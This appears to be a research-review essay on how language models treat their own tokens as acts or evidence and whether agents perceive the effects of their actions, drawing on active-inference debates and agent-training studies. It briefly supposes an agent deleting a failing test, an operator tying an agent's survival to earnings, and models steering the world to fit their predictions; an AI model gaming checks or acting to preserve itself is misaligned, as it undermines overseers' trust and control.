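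*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) explains that the two calculations nearly agree when most of the evidence about the hidden factor comes from how the world responds, and differ a lot when most of it comes from the expert's choices. They therefore differ less for a programming agent that runs its code after every change than for an agent that answers questions about obscure papers from memory.

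Sometimes a model's choice does make something true. Ortega and colleagues note that if opening a box caused the prize to be there, the model's certainty after opening it would be justified. Fiction works the same way. If a model writing a story names the detective Maxwell, that is the detective's name, and later sentences should be consistent with it.

Reasoning is a harder case because the argument for intervening assumes a reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion its information allows, so its own choice can't tell it anything new. A network with a limited number of layers doesn't meet that assumption. When it writes that 17 × 20 is 340, the token may record a result it could not otherwise use at the next step, and ignoring the token as evidence would waste the calculation. A well-designed model would rely on its own arithmetic but give no weight to its guesses about a paper's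 author. Knowing which words are its own would help but would not be enough.

### Teaching a model to discount its own choices

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. The learner samples an action from its own predictions, and an expert who knows θ then reveals what they would have done. Training raises the probability that the learner gives to the expert's action, but the learner's own action is the one that enters the record, and later events follow from it. For observations, the learner trains on what happens. With the two boxes, it finds a frog half the time and learns to expect a prize with probability 1/2.

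The network needs no special machinery for interventions. Ortega and colleagues prove that, with enough training and a flexible enough network, its ordinary predictions come to equal those of the expert with past actions treated as interventions. In their notation, P stands for the learner and Q for the expert and the environment:

P(aₜ | past actions, past observations) = Q(aₜ | do(past actions), past observations)

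The method needs an expert who can respond to situations the learner got itself into, so recordings are not enough. If a recording shows the expert opening box 1 and the learner opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next, and a different recording may come from a game with the prize elsewhere. Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem. Conversation is harder still because either party may produce any word, so the model has to learn to handle each word both as an action and as an observation. With a vocabulary of two symbols, there are 8 possible histories of length three, but 64 if each symbol also has an intervened version. Role markers could help a network tell the two versions apart, as long as nobody else writes in the assistant's turn.

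Douglas and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, retraining a model on its own games. In their test game, a player tries to open a padlock with 15 switches by flipping one switch per turn. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five vary. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so when they flip one of the last five switches, it ends up in the right position. A small transformer trained on the experts' games learned to expect this. When it played, it had to guess the last five settings, but it still predicted that the lock would open.

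Douglas and colleagues measured this overconfidence as the divergence between the predicted and actual chances of success. Retraining the transformer on its own games, with its failures labelled as failures, reduced the measure from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of games it solved hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. The transformer was still guessing, but it had largely stopped making predictions as if its guesses were based on expert knowledge. Douglas and colleagues leave to later work the question of whether this carries over to large language models.

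Ortega and colleagues draw a parallel between treating actions as interventions and a mechanism in the brain. When the motor system sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then take into account the sensations the movement will cause. Researchers have suggested that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

A transformer has something a little like this copy. The activations that produced a token remain available at later positions through the key-value cache, so the network can compare what it predicted with what arrived. But it also makes a prediction before each word a user types, whereas the brain sends a motor copy only when it issues a command. The network therefore can't identify who wrote the next word just from having made a prediction. It would have to infer this from how well its predictions match the text, or from what it learned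 in training.

### Training on one side of the conversation

In pretraining, a model learns from every token in a document. Post-training usually changes this, so that the model learns only from the assistant's tokens. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), which trains models to use image-processing tools, gives the standard form, written here with x for the tokens of the transcript:

loss = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

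The mask mₜ is 1 for the assistant's reasoning, tool requests and answers, and 0 for the user's words and the tool's results. When a user asks for 17 × 23 and a calculator returns 391, the loss measures how well the model predicted the calculator request and its own final "391", but not how well it predicted the question or the calculator's "391", although the network still takes both as input.

*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) describes leaving the prompt out of the loss as the most common practice when training models to follow instructions. Developers do the same for agents. *WEAVE* (2026), which trains programming agents, leaves out tool results, file contents and test output because they are observations, not behaviour to learn.

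Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts and favours the successful ones, gives a further reason for the mask. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, explains that without a mask the model would learn to reproduce the rows the database returned, which the model never chose. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that a wrong mask "quietly poisons everything" and recommends that the software build the mask piece by piece as the transcript grows.

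With the mask, training treats acting and perceiving differently, but the network still computes its predictions in the same way for every token. Training directly shapes the predictions in the assistant's turns, while those in other turns change only as a side effect.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Here too, the mask depends on a token's role, not on who wrote it. Chatterjee and colleagues used three collections of examples, including one whose answers were written by an older OpenAI model and another that draws on websites such as Stack Exchange. The model being trained wrote none of these words, even though they appear in the assistant's turn. The unmasked tokens match the ones the model emitted only when it trains on its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning.

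Developers also don't need to mask the prompt completely to train a useful assistant. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models, varying the weights on the prompt and the response in the training loss. They averaged the results on five benchmarks for each of 15 combinations of model and data, and the usual choice of ignoring the prompt was never the best. A low to moderate weight on the prompt often did better. Training on the response but not the prompt is a convention that developers could relax.

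Developers could also train a model to write the user's side of a conversation. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this with base models in *Flipping the Dialogue*, using about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. For such a model, the user's turns are output and the assistant's replies are input. A base model can learn either part, so which words count as a model's own depends partly on which side its developers trained it to write.

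### Predicting other people's text

If training concentrates on the assistant's words, a model might get worse at predicting everyone else's. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found this in Llama 2 and OLMo, two older model families. It compared the base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. The RLHF versions were worse at predicting the next token on nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers and news. They were also worse on collections of conversations with assistants, the type of text nearest to their training. Further training on each collection did not close the gap.

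The post-trained models gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on their own output, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. But on text that people had written, the post-trained models spread their probabilities over slightly more tokens than the base models did.

Li and colleagues suggest that the two changes are connected. A system that writes a long answer needs to rely on what it will write later, so predictable output helps. When they sampled 100 answers to the same prompt from a post-trained model, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in about 60 of them on average. These shared passages came in much the same order, like the headings of an outline. Li and colleagues argue that a model of fixed size must make some trade-off, because to predict other people it has to keep open possibilities that an agent does better to rule out.

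Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested newer models on a different kind of prediction. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to what each participant did. In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model beat its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The gap is small but has grown, from 0.02 standard deviations for the instruction-trained versions of Qwen2 to 0.16 for those of Qwen3.5. If the post-trained models were merely too confident, their most likely answer should have matched the participant's choice at least as often as the base model's did, but it matched less often.

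Naous and colleagues report contrary evidence from a test of how well models predicted what real users typed to ChatGPT. The base version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had an average surprisal of 6.6 bits per token, while the post-trained version had 4.7. The comparison was not quite even, because the post-trained model had detailed instructions on how to write like a user and may also have been more familiar with the format of a conversation. A model they trained on users' turns reached 2.5 bits, so there was much about users that the ordinary post-trained model had not learned.

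Post-training therefore seems to make models worse at predicting people in many but not all settings. This shows that the model's predictions favour one kind of text, but not that the model can tell, while reading a passage, whether it wrote it.

### Recognising its own answers

To test whether models can tell their own words from others', Asvin G. and Lindsey had five post-trained models, including Llama-3.1-70B, answer the same 20 questions. Each model then read all five sets of answers while the researchers measured the entropy of its predictions, or how uncertain it was about each next token. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. One model writing more predictable text can't explain this result, because all five models would then have been least uncertain about that model's answers.

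Models with about 2 billion parameters showed almost no effect, while in models with about 70 billion the entropy was 0.14 to 0.58 bits per token lower on their own answers than on the others' answers.

It also depended on the stage of training. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared four versions of OLMo-3 from successive stages, placing the answers in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, or in plain text without role markers.

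| Version of OLMo-3 | Less uncertain about its own answers than about others'? |
|---|---|
| Base model | no |
| After supervised fine-tuning | only in the assistant's turn |
| After training on preferences between answers | in all three formats |
| After reinforcement learning | in all three formats, by a wider margin |

The difference depends on the role marker in the second row, as we would expect if it came from training on the assistant's turns, but not in the later rows. The effect appeared before the model trained on its own attempts, which surprised Asvin G. and Lindsey, and they have no full explanation for it.

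Part of the effect may come from surprisal. In the earlier three-token example, text from a writer with different habits was on average 1.3 bits per token more surprising than the model's own samples. Over ten tokens, the difference adds up to about 13 bits, so a network that tracked it could distinguish the two quite reliably. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that surprising tokens make the next prediction less certain, even in a base model. They also found that in a post-trained model with chat formatting, entropy fell even when the latest token was exactly as surprising as expected, so the format itself makes the model more certain.

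The activations also differ. Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the assistant's turns in a conversation with text from a smaller model, keeping the format and the model reading it the same. The network then encoded entropy and surprisal along almost entirely different directions in its activations. This is some evidence that it represents whether the text is its own, or at least resembles its own. But a representation may have little influence on what the model does. When Asvin G. and Lindsey moved the activations along the entropy directions they had found in the model's own text, the entropy of its output hardly changed.

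### Comparing the text with a plan

The same researchers looked for a record of what the model intended to write, which would be a closer parallel to the brain's motor copy. When a user asks for a food and why it is interesting, a base model gives varied answers, but the post-trained Llama-3.1-70B returns to the same few foods. When the researchers prefilled its reply with "Haggis is", its later predictions were less certain than when the user had asked about haggis.

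The researchers then told the model that there was a 50% chance that somebody else had written the beginning of its reply, and asked it to judge, after answering, whether this was so. In five subject areas where short prefills were reliably detectable, when the reply had been prefilled, the model put the probability of this at between 0.56 and 0.99.

To test what the verdict relied on, Asvin G. and Lindsey edited the key-value cache. They replaced the stored keys and values for the user's open question with those for a request to describe haggis, and left the reply unchanged. In four of the five areas, the probability of reporting a prefill fell below 0.01, and in the fifth it fell to 0.16. In all eight areas they tried, the reverse edit made the model report prefills that had never happened. Both edits worked even after the model had finished its answer. So the model seems to store something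 like a plan in the keys and values for the user's words, and to compare the reply with that plan when it gives a verdict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence of a similar comparison between intentions and text.

This comes closer to telling an act from an event than low entropy does, because the plan came before the words. But the verdict doesn't use the network's representation of surprisal, because nothing changed when the researchers applied only the part of the edit that lay along its directions. The comparison also seems to happen only when the model has to report on a prefill, while the brain is thought to use its copies of motor commands all the time. Editing the plan was enough to change the verdict, so the model detects a mismatch between plan and text, and it would accept an inserted opening as its own if the opening happened to agree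 with the plan.

### The assistant or the pirate

A model can also judge whether it wrote a text that comes from outside the conversation, for which it has no stored plan to consult. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' self-awareness, describes this as inferring authorship from statistical regularities in the text, without memory of writing it.

G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama-3.1-70B write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles, then asked it whether it had written them. It answered yes with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for summaries written by people. The probability was about as high for summaries written by its base model as for its own.

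G. then had the same post-trained model write summaries as different characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. As the ordinary assistant, the model claimed as its own 89% of the summaries it had written as the librarian but only 5% of those it had written as the pirate. As the pirate, it claimed 97% of the dragon's summaries, but as the dragon it claimed only 30% of the pirate's. Since the same weights produced all the summaries, the model's answers depended on the style of the character it was playing, not on which system had written the text.

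Predictability alone doesn't explain the model's answers, because it can predict the Declaration of Independence very easily but correctly denies having written it. G. suggests that a model playing a distinctive character compares how well that character and the ordinary assistant would each predict the text. No other character G. tried worked as well as the assistant in this comparison, which fits the idea that post-training makes the assistant's role special.

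Other studies have had less success. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on whether they had written a text, and most scored below the 90% that a model would get by always answering no if all ten were equally likely to be the author. The models did little better than chance when asked which of the ten had written it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes the question as contested and lists earlier studies on both sides. Much may depend on how recognition is tested, because a model whose predictions differ for its own text may still answer no when asked whether it wrote that text.

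### From telling words apart to treating them as acts

These experiments give us a reason to label emitted tokens as active in large post-trained models, which process their own answers differently from other models' answers. The reason is much weaker for base models, where Asvin G. and Lindsey found almost no difference. The same transcript could therefore need different labels depending on which model is processing it. The pirate example also shows that the way a model distinguishes its own words from others' needn't match the distinction between emitted and received tokens.

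Even if a model could sort text by author perfectly, that would not show that it represents its words as its own acts. Strangers to Themselves notes that ordinary classifiers can identify with high accuracy which model wrote a text, though they wrote none of it themselves. The prize-or-frog problem concerns what a model infers from its choice after making it. A model could recognise the choice perfectly as its own and still take it as a sign of where the prize was.

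Lower entropy after a model reads its own words doesn't show whether the model makes the mistake that Ortega and colleagues describe, because entropy here measures uncertainty about the next words, not about the facts. A model can assign high probability to more text about Maxwell without assigning high probability to the claim that Maxwell wrote the paper.

A more direct test would measure what the model expects to find. Suppose it gives "Maxwell" a probability of 20%, the sampling code picks that name, and the model then searches for the author. If it treats the name as its own act, it should still give a probability of about 20% that the search result will name Maxwell. If it treats the name as evidence, the probability should be much higher, as it should be when a well-informed user has supplied the name. Douglas and colleagues made this kind of measurement with the padlock, by comparing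 a small transformer's predicted success with its actual success. The experiments on recognition measured language models' certainty about the next words and whether the models claimed to have written them, but not what the models inferred about the world from their own words.

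## Does a language model perceive the effects of what it does?

A language model that runs code can perceive many effects of its actions within seconds, because the results come back into its context as text. Effects that appear after the run has ended reach it much later or not at all. People who disagree about whether language models perceive the effects of what they do are often thinking of effects with different delays.

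A system can have a Markov blanket without sensing the effects of its actions, because the four-way division permits certain influences between states but does not require all of them. A church clock, for example, could have a blanket even though nothing its chimes cause ever reaches the mechanism. The division describes an agent only if active states change external states and those changes then affect sensory states.

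Suppose an agent has to repair a program that gives the number of days in a month. It runs a test, and the terminal, the text interface through which it sends commands to the computer, shows that the program returned 28 days for February 2028 instead of 29. The agent edits the program's file to give February an extra day every fourth year, runs the test again and reads that the program passed. The second result reflects the edit. But the new rule is wrong for 2100, which is not a leap year, and nothing in this run reveals the mistake.

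### Learning from text and learning by acting

*Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr, Clark, Friston and colleagues, 2024) argues that generative AI, unlike living things, learns passively. Brains and language models both rely on generative models, which can produce the kind of data they have learned from. An animal's model must also capture and control how the animal's own movements change what it senses. The animal keeps testing its model by intervening in the world, which Pezzulo and colleagues consider essential to genuine understanding. For example, a toddler can push a cup off a table to find out what happens, while a language model in pretraining can only read descriptions of falling cups.

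*A tale of two densities*, another paper on active inference, describes an organism's generative model as a control system that selects actions to keep the organism within its normal bounds. On this view, a model that only describes the world does not serve the main purpose of a generative model.

Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, point out that animals act on the world over several timescales. Almost every sensation follows an action, such as an eye movement. Over longer periods, animals act to meet their needs, and so select much of the experience they learn from. Over even longer periods, groups change the environments their members grow up in. A language model in training has no such influence, because it can't choose what to read or ignore.

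Pezzulo, Parr and Friston also concede that a large and varied enough dataset might contain everything an agent would have discovered by acting, in which case it wouldn't matter how the data came about. They accept that learning by acting does not require a physical body, and give the example of a digital sports coach that learns from athletes' results which advice works. Their objection is therefore mainly to how language models learn, and less to the fact that they deal in text.

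### The gap between deployment and training

Kulveit and colleagues reply that language models differ from living things mostly in degree. A model's output affects the world even though the model has no physical body. They locate the difference in perception. They treat training as perception, so a model perceives an effect only when the effect appears in its training text. When they wrote in 2023, developers trained a new generation of a model about once a year, and the training data mostly did not include the effects of the previous generation's actions.

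They expected developers to close this gap in three ways, which they listed from the loosest loop to the tightest:

1. Developers train the next generation on text that includes the current model's published output.
2. Developers use conversations between a model and its users to fine-tune later versions of the same model.
3. A model learns continuously, with its own output and users' responses updating its weights as they arrive.

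In a tighter loop, the delay is shorter, the later model keeps more of the earlier one's weights, and the interactions make up more of the training data. Their share of the training data can make a large difference. If a model's actions led to a billion tokens of new text and its successor trained on ten trillion, only one token in ten thousand would contain any information about what the earlier model had done.

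Kulveit and colleagues predict that closing the loop between action and perception would lead models to change the world to match their predictions, even if no developer intended this. They also expect it to make models more aware of themselves. They imagine a person whose only sensory input is a stream of pictures from dozens of security cameras. Knowing their own hair colour would help this person find themselves in the pictures, but waving a hand and looking for the movement would also work very well.

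Models could already search the web in 2023, and Kulveit and colleagues count this as a minimal version of the loop. They consider it incomplete because what a model does in deployment has no effect on its later training. Tschantz, by contrast, thinks the loop already closes within a conversation, for example when the user answers a model's question. The two positions differ over whether perceiving an effect has to change the weights. A dog can turn towards a noise without learning anything lasting from it, which suggests that perception doesn't require such a change. But a system that never learned from the effects of its actions would lack something animals have, so it makes sense to distinguish three loops.

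| Loop | How an effect comes back | Usual delay | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a run | a tool's result or a user's answer enters the context | seconds to hours | activations and later tokens |
| Across runs | a later run loads a saved note | hours to months | the later run's context |
| Across training | developers train on transcripts or on text from the web | weeks to years | weights |

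### Effects that come back within a run

An agent that runs code supports Tschantz's position better than an ordinary conversation does. In a conversation, a language model mostly writes directly into the text it observes. The agent repairing the calendar program can't write the terminal's output itself, and that output depends on a file the agent's command has changed.

The terminal also hides much of the computer's state. In *ECHO*, a study of agents that work in a terminal, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) point out that terminal output shows error messages and printed results but not the whole file system or every running program. The agent therefore has to infer what its commands did. The computer's state fits Friston's description of external states as hidden much better than the stored context does.

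In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) doubt that such a loop makes a language model an agent. They describe the model as reactive, because a prompt sets it going and it then follows a fixed, though partly random, path to the next output. They accept that feeding its output back to it, and connecting it to tools and plans, gives the model some of the initiative and lets it partly reshape that path. But they hold that a language model never detects its own mistakes unless someone prompts it to look.

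Present agents don't fit this last claim. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained language models to predict how computer environments respond to an agent. In 129 pieces of reasoning from such models, it counted 1,347 places where the model interrupted itself with "Wait!" to re-examine a prediction, an average of about ten per piece. No user had asked for these checks. In the calendar example, the failed test does prompt the agent to look for a mistake, but the agent chose to run the test.

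An agent can read a result without recognising it as an effect of its own action. Suppose a colleague corrects the calendar program while the agent is editing a different copy. The test passes, and the agent may wrongly credit its own edit. To avoid this, it needs to have some idea of what the test would have shown without the edit and what the edit should change. Whether agents perceive their effects therefore depends partly on how well they predict them.

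### Learning to predict the terminal's replies

Shrivastava and colleagues removed part of the mask that usually keeps agents from learning to predict tool results. To the usual reinforcement learning, they added a second loss for the terminal's replies:

total loss = loss on the model's own tokens + λ × average surprisal of the terminal's replies

They set λ, the weight on the second loss, to 0.05. The replies were already in the transcripts, so this needed no extra attempts.

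The researchers compared models trained with and without the second loss on TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 tasks. With the second loss, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 5.2% of the tasks on one attempt, up from 2.7%, and a model with 14 billion solved 10.8%, up from 5.2%. A third model, first trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations, improved only from 7.6% to 7.9%. The models are small and their scores are low, but all three also improved on the researchers' own test sets.

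The usual training made the models better at solving tasks but barely better at predicting the terminal's replies. Adding the second loss reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's average surprisal at those replies by about three quarters on tasks like those in training and by about 30% on less familiar ones. The researchers measured this on sessions recorded by a stronger model, so the improvement extended beyond the results of actions the smaller model usually takes. An agent can evidently learn to act better without learning much about the effects of its actions, at least when the reward comes only from the final test.

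Shrivastava and colleagues then removed the reward and let an already trained model keep acting while it learned only to predict the replies to its own commands. At its best point in the next 100 training steps, its success rate was 3.8 percentage points higher on tasks similar to its earlier ones. It gained 10 points on a set of Python tasks, after the researchers discarded attempts with malformed commands, but lost 3.9 on a set of broader tasks. Choosing the best point in a run somewhat overstates the method's benefit. Even so, this is the closest thing here to an agent that improves by acting and correcting its predictions, without being told whether it has succeeded.

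When prediction was given too much weight (λ = 0.2), however, some runs collapsed into sessions in which the terminal's output was easy to predict but no longer useful. The second loss rewards accurate predictions of the replies given the preceding commands, but it doesn't reward choosing commands with predictable replies. So although the collapse resembles the dark-room problem, it could be a side effect of conflicting updates from the two losses to the same weights. It is therefore weak evidence for the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues that such agents would make the world fit their predictions.

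### Predicting before acting

The Qwen Team tested whether learning to predict an environment helps a model act in it. The team used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter model to predict the next response of a terminal, a search engine or other software from the history and the latest action. During this training, the model used no tools and predicted one response at a time. The team then used the model as an agent without further training.

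| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 64.5% | 67.9% |
| Calling functions (BFCL v4), absent from the prediction training | 62.3% | 71.3% |

The team also found places in the agent's reasoning on the terminal tasks where it explicitly predicted what would happen next, and compared these predictions with what happened. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

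In one task, the model had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the model predicted that adding a mail-routing rule would be enough, because it thought the server chose a route before checking the recipient. It tried variations on this idea until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would check the recipient first and never reach the routing rule. It added the address to the list of known recipients, and the setup passed every test.

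The Qwen Team calls the rise in accuracy direct evidence that the agent acts better because it predicts better. The mail server example supports this, but the overall figures show only a correlation. The same training may have improved the model's general reasoning or its knowledge of software, which would help with both predicting and acting. The accuracy figures also cover only turns in which the model wrote down a prediction, and the two versions may have made predictions in different situations.

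This experiment also bears on the argument about passive learning, because the model improved at acting by studying recorded sessions, which showed the consequences of actions it had not taken. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston concede that a rich enough dataset might make up for not acting, and this result supports that, at least for computer environments.

But recordings have the weakness that Ortega and colleagues showed with the prize and the frog. An engineer who types a command to delete a folder usually knows that the folder exists, so in recordings the command nearly always works. A model trained on these recordings would be too confident when it guesses a folder's name. In Shrivastava and colleagues' training, each reply follows the model's own command, so the training data reflect how often its guesses fail.

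### Effects that come back through notes

The loop within a run does not include effects that appear after the run ends. Suppose that a month after the repair, an insurance company reports that the calendar program gives February 2100 one day too many. In a new run, the model can connect the report to the earlier edit only if the original conversation is still in its context or it can read something saved, such as a note or a log of changes.

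*Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how people perceive threats from agents, describes agents as usually keeping short-term memory in the context window and long-term knowledge in a separate, searchable store. Barandiaran and Almendros compare language models to Leonard, the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goals. A note reading "fixed February, all tests pass" would mislead the new run about its predecessor's work, while one reading "added a day every fourth year" would show it where the mistake was.

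*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that the effects of an agent's actions often remain scattered across separate tool calls and short-lived responses. The loop through notes therefore depends on consistently recording what was done and later checking the results. No single run completes this loop, because one run makes the edit and a later run learns of the mistake.

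### Effects that come back through training

Reinforcement learning lets the results of a model's actions change its weights, but usually in practice environments that developers set up, before the model is deployed. The calendar program's failure in 2100 would affect the weights only if a developer later trained on the bug report. Kulveit and colleagues found that deployed models lack this link between their actions and their weights.

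Their first route, through published output, is the weakest. Unselected samples of a model's own text would teach it nothing about how the world responded, because they contain the text and not its effects. The model could learn something from which answers people chose to publish, and more from their corrections and complaints. But a complaint about the calendar program rarely names the model that wrote the code, so training on it could teach a model about leap years and nothing about its own actions.

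Teoharie (2026), in *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?*, considers two possible effects of the spread of generated text, by some accounts to 30–40% of content. Models might lose touch with the world because they train on less text by people who have experienced it. Or they might complete the loop from action to perception, because the text they train on includes reactions to what earlier models wrote. The second outcome depends on developers keeping those reactions in the data when they filter out generated text.

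### A world model without the free energy principle

Teoharie agrees with Pezzulo and colleagues that language models do not operate under the free energy principle. The models have no direct connection to the world and do not update themselves much during conversations. They also predict their own next words rather than the user's, whereas a system operating under the principle predicts its input.

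This last reason is weaker than it looks because the network also predicts each word the user types, and Shrivastava and colleagues showed that developers can train it to predict received tokens better.

Teoharie adds that a language model under the free energy principle would steer its users towards silence, because receiving no queries is the easiest situation to predict. This is the dark-room objection again, and the usual answer applies, since silence would be surprising for an assistant whose goal distribution favoured conversation.

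Teoharie considers it more important that language models can capture part of the human world model without building one themselves. People built that model by acting, their language describes it, and training transfers some of it to the network. Someone can learn from another person that it is raining and take an umbrella, but nobody learns to ride a bicycle by listening to instructions.

Some evidence supports this division. Teoharie cites a study by Xu and co-workers that compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,400 words. The models matched people closely on qualities such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, less closely on sensory qualities, and least on qualities related to movement. Models also trained on images did better on visual qualities. Passive learning seems to leave gaps mostly where people learn by using their bodies.

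The argument also assumes that similar behaviour in similar environments points to similar world models, but this inference can fail. A calendar program that adds a day every fourth year gives the same answers as a correct one for every year from 1901 to 2099, so nobody could tell them apart by testing those years. A language model's world model may likewise match ours on everything people usually ask about but differ elsewhere.

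Teoharie concludes that live feedback may help language models but is not necessary, because people have already built a world model. That may be true for knowing how calendars or mail servers work. But no existing text describes what an agent's latest edit did to the program it is editing, so the agent has to run the program and read the result.

### Does an agent need its own existence at stake?

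Barandiaran and Almendros require three things of an agent, so closing the loop would not be enough to make a language model one. They illustrate the requirements with a bacterium swimming towards sugar. First, an agent must produce or at least sustain itself, much as López-Díaz and Gershenson require for autonomy. Second, its norms must come from what it needs to continue existing, so that sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad. Third, it must be the source of its exchanges with the world. A hospital patient whose nurse does everything for them does not meet this third requirement, even if they benefit from the care, because the nurse is the one acting.

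They find that language models fail the first two conditions and only partly meet the third. The calendar agent shows why better feedback doesn't change this. It reads the failed test and responds to it, but the failure doesn't threaten the agent's existence, and a user decided what counts as passing. If the agent deleted the test, it would carry on as before, whereas a bacterium that lost its ability to detect sugar would still starve.

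Accounts of active inference often also tie action to survival. The textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* says that living organisms engage in active inference "in virtue of their existence". *Active inference goes to school*, a paper on learning, describes action as moving a system towards the states it expects to be in, which are the states that help it survive. According to Pezzulo and colleagues, acting to stay alive gives living things a "sense of mattering" on which their later knowledge is based. Kulveit and colleagues require outputs that affect the world, a path by which the effects return, and training that reduces prediction error, but they don't require that the system act to survive.

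An operator could try to give a software agent something to lose by making it pay for its computing time out of what it earns and shutting it down when the money runs out. Failed repairs would then threaten its continued operation, and it might learn to avoid them. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that the operator invented this need, whereas a bacterium's needs follow from what it is made of. But they also allow norms that do not come from metabolism. A person's habits can sustain one another and form an identity worth preserving, such as that of a philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right. It would be harder to deny such norms to an agent whose activity sustained its own habits in a similar way, though a model with fixed weights does not strengthen its habits by using them.

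The two sides agree that the feedback exists but disagree about what else an agent needs, so no experiment on feedback can settle the dispute. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves note that language models can easily count as agents if thinking is processing information about the world, as many philosophers have held.

### Are text and tool results enough of a world?

People who accept the loop may still doubt that text is a rich enough world to act in. Pezzulo and colleagues say that the generative models of living things are anchored to the body and the world. Teoharie describes text as a different ecological niche, so even a language model with a complete loop would probably learn about different hidden causes than people do. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the fact that a system acts and perceives through text should not obscure how similar it is to other active inference agents.

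How much text leaves out about an action's effects depends on the task. A calendar program is text, and running it shows directly what an edit did. If an agent orders office chairs, it can read the receipt and the delivery notice, but it learns whether the chairs are comfortable only if somebody sits in one and writes back.

Terminals also differ in how much of the relevant information they display. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained a model only on the terminal's replies to its commands, it improved on the Python tasks, where errors and printed values often showed what needed changing. It got worse on the broader tasks, where more of what mattered was in settings and running processes that the terminal did not display. They suspect that this difference explains the results. If so, an agent that perceives only text can learn from the effects that the text reports, but may learn the wrong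 lesson when the text leaves them out.
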